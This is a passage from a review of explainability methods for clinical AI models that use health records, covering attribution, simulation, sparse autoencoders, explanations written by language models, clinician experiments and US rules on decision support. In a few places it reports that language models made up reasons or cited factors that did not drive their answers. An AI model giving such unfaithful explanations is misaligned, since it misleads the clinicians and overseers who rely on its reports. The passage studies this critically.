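| xMICD with Elixhauser anchors | 0.868 | 0.818 | 0.829 |
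| xMICD with CCSR anchors | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.840 |

xMICD predicted as well as the unreadable embeddings when used with boosted trees, but somewhat worse with a neural network. Plain columns were just as good in the intensive care data, which contained only 811 different codes. All the models used codes from the visit or stay they were predicting, so the outcome may have leaked into the inputs and made the scores higher than they would be at the bedside.

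The Elixhauser rows give reason to doubt the column names. Both rows use the same groups, yet replacing yes-or-no values with similarities raised the accuracy from 0.595 to 0.868. The similarities must therefore carry a lot of information besides whether the patient has a disease in the group. For example, a column named "kidney disease" may help the model recognise patients with diabetes, in which case the name would poorly describe the information the model uses.

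One of the researchers' examples shows how this could mislead a doctor. They also tried a version whose anchors are single codes spread widely across the embedding space. SHAP then linked predicted deaths in intensive care to the anchor Z66, "do not resuscitate", although that code was not among the most influential when each code had its own column. Vatiwutipong and colleagues see this as a way to discover hidden clinical contexts, and explain that a high value does not mean the patient has such an order. But a doctor who saw "do not resuscitate" among the reasons for a score would probably assume that the patient has one. The researchers rated xMICD's interpretability themselves, using criteria from earlier work, and did not test it with clinicians.

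### How Delphi-2M predicts the next event

Developers train a record foundation model on a very large number of patient histories and can then use it for many kinds of prediction. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The model uses the top-level ICD-10 code for each disease, the person's age at first diagnosis, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

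From this history the model calculates a rate, λ, for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The rates determine both what is likely to happen next and when:

P(next event is *k*) = λ*ₖ* / Σλ, and average time until the next event = 1 / Σλ

Suppose a person's yearly rates are 0.03 for a heart attack, 0.02 for a stroke and 0.05 for everything else. The rates add up to 0.10, so the average wait for the next event is ten years, and there is a 30% chance that it will be a heart attack. The model recalculates the rates after each new event.

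Delphi-2M's average accuracy was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It was 0.67 on the records of 1.93 million Danes, without retraining. A single blood test (HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar) predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

### How record models explain their forecasts

Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP to calculate how much each token in a history contributed to a forecast. In one person, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. This example supports grouping the codes, since the series matters more than any one code in it. They calculated the contributions for the moment just before the cancer diagnosis, so some of those codes may have recorded early signs of the cancer.

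They also used SHAP to show how long a disease affects the forecast. A cancer diagnosis raised predicted mortality for years, while the effect of septicaemia (blood poisoning) disappeared quickly. A conventional survival analysis of the data showed the same difference, which is better evidence than a doctor's impression that the result is right.

Other SHAP results reflected how UK Biobank had collected its data. Some participants had linked hospital records and others did not. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data in their history. An explanation that attributes a high septicaemia risk to an earlier hospital diagnosis may therefore mean only that the person had linked hospital records. Shmatko and colleagues also caution against treating links between diseases as causal.

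Du and colleagues trained the newer model, BERT-LER, on about half of a dataset of 75 million patients. They first trained it to fill in hidden entries instead of predicting the next one, then retrained it for specific outcomes. For patients with controlled asthma, it predicted a loss of control with an accuracy of 0.682, compared with 0.647 for boosted trees.

Du and colleagues explained these predictions with Integrated Gradients because, unlike SHAP, it does not need more computation as the history gets longer. The highest-ranked tokens included asthma severity codes, albuterol and chronic lung disease, all of which make medical sense. However, each laboratory test gets a single attribution that covers both the order and the result. Removing the results while keeping the orders lowered accuracy only from 0.682 to 0.676 for predicting asthma, but from 0.867 to 0.698 for predicting low blood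 sodium. A doctor therefore has more reason in the sodium task than in the asthma task to think that a laboratory test's attribution reflects its result.

The model also accepts at most 512 tokens or five years of history and drops the oldest events first. It would not receive a diagnosis the invented patient was given eight years ago, so the absence of that diagnosis from an explanation would not mean that the model gave it little weight.

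Another approach is to train a second model to imitate the first and explain the imitation. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *X-FEMR* for a foundation model trained on 2.57 million records. For transfers to intensive care, their imitation found only a quarter of the positive cases, and they acknowledge a mismatch with the original. Established predictors made up 31% of the events that SHAP highlighted for long hospital stays and 27% for transfers, which they regard as good agreement. Even a much higher share would show only that the explanations look sensible. Applying SHAP directly to the original model, as with Delphi-2M, at least describes that model rather than an imitation.

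### Whether a simulated future is an explanation

Delphi-2M can also simulate a patient's future by drawing the next event and its time at random according to the rates, adding them to the history, and repeating. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists several other health-record models that do the same. *INTERVenE* (2026) adds a risk curve that shows how the forecast changes at each step of an admission.

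Suppose 27 of 100 simulated futures for the invented patient include intensive care, 20 of them after respiratory failure. Her doctor can then see what the model predicts will go wrong, which the 27% alone doesn't show. But the simulations don't show which parts of her history led to this prediction, so they add detail to the forecast without explaining it. To explain it, a developer could remove all six diabetes codes, simulate again and compare the results. This would take many simulations, because with only 100, chance alone can easily shift the 27% by four or five percentage points.

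A single simulated future is a poor guide to what will happen to a patient. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future for each of more than 60,000 people, starting at age 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for simulations based only on age and sex. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct. The simulated diagnosis rates for the whole group at ages 70 to 75 were close to the real rates, so the simulations are more useful for planning services than for predicting one patient's diagnoses.

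The simulated events are also entries in a record. *Medical world models* (2026) argues that models of this kind need to separate changes in the patient from artefacts of how staff observe and record them. For example, a simulated test may appear because doctors usually order it at that point. *Medical world models in healthcare* adds that foundation models generally don't represent how a treatment would change the patient's condition. Adding a drug to the invented patient's history and simulating again would show what usually follows that prescription in the records, not what the drug would do for her.

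### Looking inside a model with sparse autoencoders

Attributions show which entries affected a model's output, but not how the model represented them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the patterns a model has learned. It expresses the numbers the model computes internally for each event as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. (Researchers usually call these patterns "features", but here that word means a model's input variables.) Yeo and colleagues used a version of this technique to find the recurring patterns in intensive care models.

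Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied it to FlatASCEND, a small model that generates coded histories. At each of ten points inside the model, an event is represented by a list of 384 numbers, *h*. The autoencoder works in two steps:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), then *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The first step scores 3,072 possible patterns and sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. The second step uses those 16 scores to approximate the original numbers, *h*. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to make the difference between *h* and its approximation, *ĥ*, as small as possible. Researchers don't specify what the patterns should mean, so they work that out afterwards from the events that activate them.

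The main data came from INSPECT, with 19,000 outpatients, and from two hospital databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. In INSPECT, the patterns became much broader between the model's input and its sixth layer:

| Patterns in the outpatient data | Input layer | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to only one token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of tokens that activate a pattern | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Respond to only one category, such as drugs or tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

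Most patterns in layer 6 still had a clear focus, with over half of their activations coming from a single category. In MIMIC-IV, one responded mainly to high troponin (a sign of heart damage), but also to a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three groups of sedatives that patients on ventilators often receive together. That pattern describes treatment rather than a disease, although a high score for it may well predict death.

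Sainsbury and colleagues then predicted deaths with a simple regression, using the patterns, the model's original internal numbers, or plain counts of each token. With complete hospital stays, the patterns scored an almost perfect 0.997 and 0.998. But these records included events that leak the outcome, such as comfort care orders. With only the information available earlier, the results were very different:

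| Data | Patterns | Original numbers | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, first year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

In two of the three datasets, the patterns predicted worse than token counts did, although the INSPECT result is based on only 41 deaths. The translation into patterns lost much of the information the model had extracted from the records.

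The patterns are also unstable. When the researchers trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the patterns in layer 6 appeared each time. They also suppressed patterns that seemed to represent a high INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, to see whether the model would lose the link between INR and the blood thinner warfarin. In three of four experiments, the effect was larger than the average for randomly chosen patterns, but it always stayed within the range that random patterns produced. So the researchers could not show that the model uses these patterns as their names suggest.

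The type of autoencoder partly determines how broad the patterns are. According to *Glyph* (2026), standard autoencoders tend to split a broad concept into many narrow ones, much as the ICD splits diabetes. *Glyph* trains its autoencoder to rebuild the data from short lists of patterns as well as long ones, which forces the patterns at the start of the list to be broad.

Such patterns help developers find possible problems in a model. If a pattern that responds to entries for sedatives or comfort care strongly predicts death, the developer can remove those entries, retrain the model and measure the effect. The patterns are not ready for doctors to use, because "high troponin pattern active" sounds like a finding about the patient, but another training run might not produce that pattern at all.

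### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn any of these results into readable prose. *NEURON* (2026) reports that such texts scored 0.81 on measures of how well people can understand them, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output. The texts covered 94% of the total SHAP contributions, but a text can mention a contribution and still describe it incorrectly.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked this on several general tabular datasets, including one about credit. The language models stated at least 90% of the input values correctly, but they made more mistakes about whether a value had helped or harmed the person. Many of these mistakes involved values that sound bad but counted in the person's favour, such as having no checking account. When nothing in the data seemed to support an unfavourable decision, some models made up a reason. The invented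 patient's "asthma −0.40" could lead to the same mistake, because asthma sounds like it should raise her risk. An explanation that reversed the sign would hide the fault that a developer needs to find.

*EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model to selected parts of the record. A separate prediction model selects passages from notes and diagnosis codes, and Integrated Gradients ranks them by their contribution to the prediction. The language model then writes five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the record. An explanation passed only if it met all 22 checks of its quotations and reasoning. For predictions of death within a year, one language model's explanations passed in 65% of cases, compared with 23% when the model had the whole record. Across all tasks and language models, the pass rate with EviGen ranged from 27% to 68%.

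These checks show whether the record supports the text, but they don't show whether the text describes what the prediction model computed. In one example, the system gives preterm birth as a reason for a high risk of attention deficit disorder and adds that such births affect the development of certain brain circuits. The added explanation may be medically correct, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the prediction model may have used the passage for a different reason. Six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations, although they could not see the records and had to assume that the quotations were real. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a fluent, well-cited text even when it is wrong.

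The language model can also make the prediction itself. Palacios and colleagues built a system called Cedar, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicts complications and treatment results in young people with diabetes and lists the record values behind each prediction. For type 2 diabetes, its average accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.700 for conventional models. Of the 70,246 values it cited, only four did not match the record. But the check allowed some leeway, so an HbA1c of 7.2% cited as 6.8% would have passed, even though a common treatment target, 7%, lies between them.

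They then tested whether the cited values affected the prediction. Hiding the ten most important ones changed the predicted probability by 0.32 on average, while hiding ten random values changed it by 0.065. This is good evidence that the values Cedar lists do affect the prediction, although hiding a single cited value rarely mattered, as with the six diabetes codes.

Studies of medical questions in text form have found much weaker links between the reasons models give and their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19% of the symptoms that models cited had influenced the answer. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental state was among the strongest influences on GPT-4o's answer, but the model's explanations rarely mentioned it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that language models' explanations help people predict how the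 models will behave. Cedar's better result may come from its structured list of values, which makes it easy to hide each one and run the model again.

Even so, Cedar's explanations rarely revealed its mistakes. Two specialists in childhood diabetes read the evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without the predicted probability, and decided which prediction each explanation supported. Cedar was wrong in 31 of these cases. At least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion in 29 of them, and both did in 24. The specialists might have noticed more with the full record, but doctors have little chance of discovering what a model missed when they see only the evidence it selected.

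Detailed reasoning can also make a simple forecast look more sophisticated than it is. Palacios and colleagues examined Cedar's errors in type 2 diabetes and found that it mostly predicted that the patient's last known state would continue. A language model given only the earlier test results and codes for the outcome being predicted scored 0.79, almost as high as the full system. For many of these patients, "no change expected since the last visit" would probably describe the prediction better than a page of reasons.

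## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

The specialists who read Cedar's evidence usually made the same mistakes as Cedar, although nearly all the values in that evidence were real. A readable explanation can therefore fail to improve a doctor's judgement. Testing whether it helps requires comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without it. In most such experiments, the prediction changed decisions and the explanation had little further effect. However, few of these experiments used health record data, and even fewer had a known right answer.

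### Liking, trust, agreement and correct decisions

Studies of explanations measure whether clinicians like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, follow the model's output more often, or make more correct decisions. Of these four outcomes, only more correct decisions benefit patients.

Much of the research stops at the first two. Of the 22 studies Liu and colleagues reviewed, 17 were qualitative, and Brown and colleagues collected clinicians' self-reported ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust" in a heartbeat classifier, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The study did not test whether the reports changed their diagnoses. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that clinicians need enough trust to use a system, but not so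 much that they defer to it when it is wrong.

Agreement with the model is closer to behaviour, but it has the same problem. Suppose the invented model gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who rejects an answer acts on the opposite one.

| What the doctor sees | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
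|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Output with a persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Output with a revealing explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 80 to 96 and improves nothing. The revealing one leaves agreement where it was, yet the doctor makes 12 more correct decisions, because she follows more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. In general:

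share of correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the share of right outputs the doctor follows, and *w* is the share of wrong outputs the doctor follows. If an explanation raises *r* and *w* by the same amount, decisions still improve on average as long as the model is right more than half the time. A merely persuasive explanation can therefore look helpful in an experiment with a good model, and always will if the model makes no mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

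For decisions about doses and other numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is (final − first) / (advice − first). A doctor who first chooses 100 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues used this measure to study a clinical decision support system and found that its advice had more impact when it came with an explanation. The measure doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so a weight of 0.5 could reflect a better decision or, if 200 ml was dangerous, a worse one.

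### Two experiments on treating sepsis

The best-known experiments on record data used the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It sorts patients into 750 groups, called states, by their vital signs, laboratory values and other data. For each state, it picks the combination of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), out of 25, that it associates with the best survival in past records.

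In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for the next hour. Each doctor did four practice cases, then twelve others drawn from a pool of 24 patients. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the data with the AI's doses, and the data with the AI's doses and an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription moved, in either direction, from what doctors chose for the same patients with the data alone.

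| What doctors saw besides the data | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's doses had a statistically significant effect with or without the explanation, while other doctors' doses did not. The explanation had no measurable additional effect. It also didn't slow the doctors down, who took about 80 seconds per case in every condition.

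On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. These ratings had no relation to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. Studies that ask clinicians which explanation they prefer may therefore be a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and watched 24 intensive care clinicians use it while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated four patients, the first without AI. For the second, they saw the AI's recommendation as text, and for the third, they saw the text with a SHAP chart. For the fourth, the text came instead with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the AI's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed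 with common practice.

The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and the AI's effect on their confidence was 1.08 points greater. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. Their choices had matched the AI's in 33% of cases without a recommendation. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect growing familiarity.

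With the AI, clinicians' agreement with the choice that most senior doctors had made without it fell from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice, only 6 matched the AI's plan completely. Half of the clinicians took only parts of the advice, for example by giving the fluid now and holding back the vasopressor to see if the patient responded. Seven never let the AI influence them. The clinicians also found the cases harder when they had the chart of alternatives than when they had no AI.

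Both experiments tested a rather weak explanation. The charts showed why a patient belonged to a state, but not why the AI recommended one dose over another in that state. One clinician saw low urea listed on a chart and asked why it should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and the clinician went against the AI's recommendation. An explanation of the dose itself might have had more effect, so these results are good evidence against feature charts of this kind but much weaker evidence against explanations in general.

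### Finding a right answer

Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so neither experiment could show whether following the AI was a good decision. Some researchers avoid this problem by using advice that is plainly dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors examined a mannequin in a simulation suite, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and received safe or unsafe recommendations for six sepsis cases. Other doctors had tried out the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

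In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. The study found no significant correlation between having unusual prescribing habits and accepting unsafe advice.

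Another solution is to ask a panel of experts for the right dose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this for 40 patients. A clinician's dose counted as agreeing with the panel's if it changed in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%. The researchers compared the doses clinicians chose without AI, with the AI's recommended dose, and with that dose plus an explanation. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, but the study had eight clinicians, so it could detect only large differences.

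### SHAP with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether better-worded explanations help. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions on hypothetical cases before and after seeing the software's result. The result appeared alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Each version had six cases, and the order varied between participants.

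Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with a clinical interpretation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness to use the system often rose from 2.97 with the result alone to 3.63 with SHAP and 4.08 with the interpretation. They did not find this longer version more complicated.

A hospital that wants its staff to use SHAP explanations should probably translate them into medical language first. The study measured acceptance, not correctness, so whether greater acceptance is desirable depends on the quality of the advice. A well-written medical reason could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

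### When the model is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the largest test with deliberately bad predictions, a chest X-ray study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and X-ray. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's prediction, which the researchers had systematically biased in three of the six. A random half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions.

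Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt performance far more than the standard model improved it. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, about a fifth, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may still help, but this study gives hospitals no reason to rely on them as protection against a biased model.

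Record data might make such a bias easier to see. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a dataset where doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, so a model learns to associate being female with lower risk. A heat map cannot show this, but an attribution could list "woman −0.4", and a doctor might object. If the developers removed sex from the inputs and the model inferred it from other columns, however, the attribution would not include that line.

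The little evidence on named values is discouraging. In the Italian comparison of explanations for predictions about COVID-19 patients, doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions when only half were right, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Orlowska also describes this comparison in a thesis. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of software for choosing antidepressants in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

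Explanations can also make decisions worse. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on experiments with images of skin disease, published in August 2026, involving 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence even when the prediction was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. The physicians resisted wrong predictions better than the lay people and performed best with no explanation.

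At least one clear result goes in the other direction. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a language model's diagnoses for radiology cases and varied the form of the explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over the diagnosis alone and by 9.7 points over a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. This seems plausible, because a radiologist can compare each step with the image but can do little with a vague reason. A SHAP chart has no such steps to check, so the result doesn't carry over to it.

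More often, the prediction accounts for most of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Experiments that present the prediction and explanation only together, such as the test of Prescience, can't separate their effects.

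### Effects on patients

Better decisions on hypothetical cases do not guarantee healthier patients. The trial of HeRO in premature infants and the trial of blood pressure warnings during surgery measured patient outcomes, but they compared a whole system with no system. To isolate the effect of explanations, a hospital would have to give every doctor the same alerts and randomly choose which alerts include reasons.

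Such a trial would need a great many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients, where *p* is the average risk. Suppose that 8% of patients die when doctors see only the alert, and that a good explanation would reduce this to 7.5%. Then *p* is 0.0775, *d* is 0.005, and each group needs about 46,000 patients. A trial could use a more common outcome, such as the time until a doctor starts the right treatment, and manage with far fewer.

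### The dispute over single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals should not expect explanations to justify decisions about individual patients. Their reason is that a heat map can mark part of a lung without showing what the model found there, so the doctor has to decide whether it was something sensible. She has no way to check, so she relies on intuition, and people tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. An explanation can also misrepresent how the model works, which she can't detect either. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for examining a model across many patients. For safety in single cases, they would rely on thorough testing of the model on patients from its own hospital and from others.

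In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer this and six other criticisms. Their most important reply is that health records, unlike images, have named values. A doctor who sees body mass index and glucose at the top of an explanation may be able to judge whether the output makes sense. She can weigh the explanation against other evidence, as she already does when a scan and a blood test disagree. If the explanation looks wrong, she can report it, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients.

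Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. Trials are slow and expensive, often exclude typical patients, and can be out of date by the time they end. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before anyone spends money on a trial. Other critics of explanation had pointed out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues reply that radiography machines are a better comparison, because their operators must be trained specialists who know something about how the machines can fail.

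Doctors can learn how a model fails without an explanation of each prediction, which weakens this last reply. They can learn from a validation study that a model performs badly in dialysis patients, just as operators can learn how a machine fails from tests of it.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither wants explanations to replace validation, and both think explanations can be useful to developers. Cinà and colleagues have also softened their position, from calling explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in their 2022 preprint to calling it "a useful tool" in the published article. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether to show explanations to doctors at the bedside. The experiments provide more evidence about some of the premises than others.

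| Premise | Who relies on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors cannot tell from an explanation whether one output is right | Ghassemi and colleagues | Mostly supported, by the biased X-ray models and the antidepressant study. The step-by-step reasoning in radiology is an exception |
| Named values make this easier than pixels do | Cinà and colleagues | No direct comparison. The Italian doctors and the specialists who read Cedar's evidence saw named values and still missed most errors |
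| Training prevents misuse | Cinà and colleagues | Hardly tested. The Italian doctors had watched a training video |
| Validation protects patients better | Ghassemi and colleagues | Indirect. Testing Epic's sepsis model on early scores only revealed its weakness, but an average result does not identify the patients for whom a model is wrong |
| Explanations help developers to find faults | Both | Supported by cases such as the asthma rule. The experiments on doctors' decisions do not test it |

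Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue that an explanation can give users a functional understanding of a model, or a sense of how it behaves, without reproducing its reasoning (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). They also expect explanations to make clinicians and AI more accurate together and to help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments on accuracy have so far produced mixed results at best. Help with justification fits what the Toronto clinicians wanted, but a doctor can use an explanation to justify a wrong decision just as easily as a right one.

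### What could do the same work

If explanations rarely help doctors recognise a wrong output, another change to the screen might. The simplest is to show the explanation only after the doctor has formed an opinion. In the skin experiments, people relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion, and HospiMedica reports that asking users to commit to a first hypothesis may reduce this effect. This takes a few seconds for a diagnosis, but it hardly works for a deterioration alert, because the alert is what brings the doctor to the patient.

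An uncertainty estimate is a more direct guide than an attribution to whether a prediction can be trusted. If the invented patient's risk is 27%, with a plausible range of 24% to 30%, the whole range lies above the alert limit of 15%. If the range is 8% to 55%, it includes the limit, and the doctor knows she has to assess the patient herself. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* notes that the version without an explanation in the skin experiments did include the model's confidence level. The physicians' best results therefore came with a simple measure of uncertainty. On chest X-rays, a classifier's confidence was also a better guide to false findings than its heat maps.

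However, uncertainty estimates can fail for unusual patients, for whom they matter most. Cinà and colleagues cite work by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, who found that such estimates do not reliably detect these patients in tabular medical data. A model may give a high-confidence prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data.

A display could also show what happened to similar past patients, for example that 12 of the 40 earlier patients most like the invented one deteriorated. This is easy to understand, but someone has to define similarity, and the outcomes may partly reflect the care those patients received. There is little evidence on how doctors use such information. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, seeing other doctors' doses had no significant effect. In the one by Sivaraman and colleagues, some clinicians found it reassuring to see what others had done, while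 three worried that it would teach beginners common mistakes.

Clinicians in the same study looked for published evidence. Eight expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids first and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Several said their trust would depend on what they had read about the system before using it, and one named a study in a leading medical journal as proof that would count. The doctors in the British experiment also gave randomised trials more weight than observational studies (3.3 compared with 3.0 out of 5). A link to a guideline or a trial can support the action that follows an alert, which no attribution can do, but it cannot show whether the model is right about this patient. If staff accept only advice that matches the guidelines, they will reject the AI's advice in the cases where it might have improved on the guidelines.

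Finally, a display could report how well the model has performed in similar patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, includes "Were patients like mine studied?" among seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. For the invented patient, the display might show that deterioration followed 45% of all alerts, but only 30% of alerts for women over 65 with pneumonia.

Small groups make such figures unreliable. If the 30% comes from 15 of 50 alerts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%. A group matched more closely to the patient would contain fewer alerts, so the range would be wider. Doctors may also fail to adjust their trust in the AI. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that clinicians tended to bring a fixed level of trust or scepticism and rarely varied it with the type of patient. They therefore suggest that developers validate recommendations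 separately for particular types of patients and introduce them in stages, so that doctors do not have to work out at the bedside where the model is weak.

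## What US and EU rules require

Laws on medical software sometimes require information about the model, such as how it has performed in similar patients, sometimes information about a single prediction, such as an attribution, and sometimes neither. The requirement depends on the data the model uses, how quickly staff have to act and who asks for the information. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. In the European Union, the AI Act adds to older laws on medical devices and data protection.

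### Four criteria for staying outside US device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, so its developers don't need FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, interprets the law's four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

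1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations but does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
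4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but it shows how FDA intends to apply the law.

Criterion 1 depends mainly on how often a measurement is taken. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, while an ECG waveform or the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between these cases, and its examples show how unclear the middle is. Software that interprets a daily metabolic panel (blood tests that include creatinine and urea) and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can stay outside device regulation. Software that uses a day's series of troponin results to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, because FDA regards the series as a pattern. The invented patient's three creatinine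 tests in two days are probably closer to the daily panel.

Criterion 4 concerns explanations. FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users, intended patients and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should include relevant details and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted values. FDA also advises putting the most useful information first to avoid overload, much as the clinicians in the interview studies wanted.

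In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this criterion. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but they did not adequately disclose its inputs or describe the datasets in enough detail, and the software gave the doctor no information about the key variables that had influenced a recommendation. FDA comes closest to asking for an attribution when it faults this last omission. However, it does not prescribe a method, and software that follows a guideline can simply show how the patient matches the guideline's conditions. FDA also does not recommend testing whether an explanation is faithful, so a plausible but wrong list of key variables could go unnoticed.

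FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they have to act urgently. Explaining an urgent alert well therefore doesn't exempt it from device regulation. The experiments on doctors' decisions support this caution, but they also raise doubts about slower decisions, because a doctor with plenty of time may still accept a wrong output. Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends the explanation to do, not on whether it works.

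### Four versions of the invented model

Small changes to the invented model would change its legal position.

| Version | Inputs | Use | Probable position in the US |
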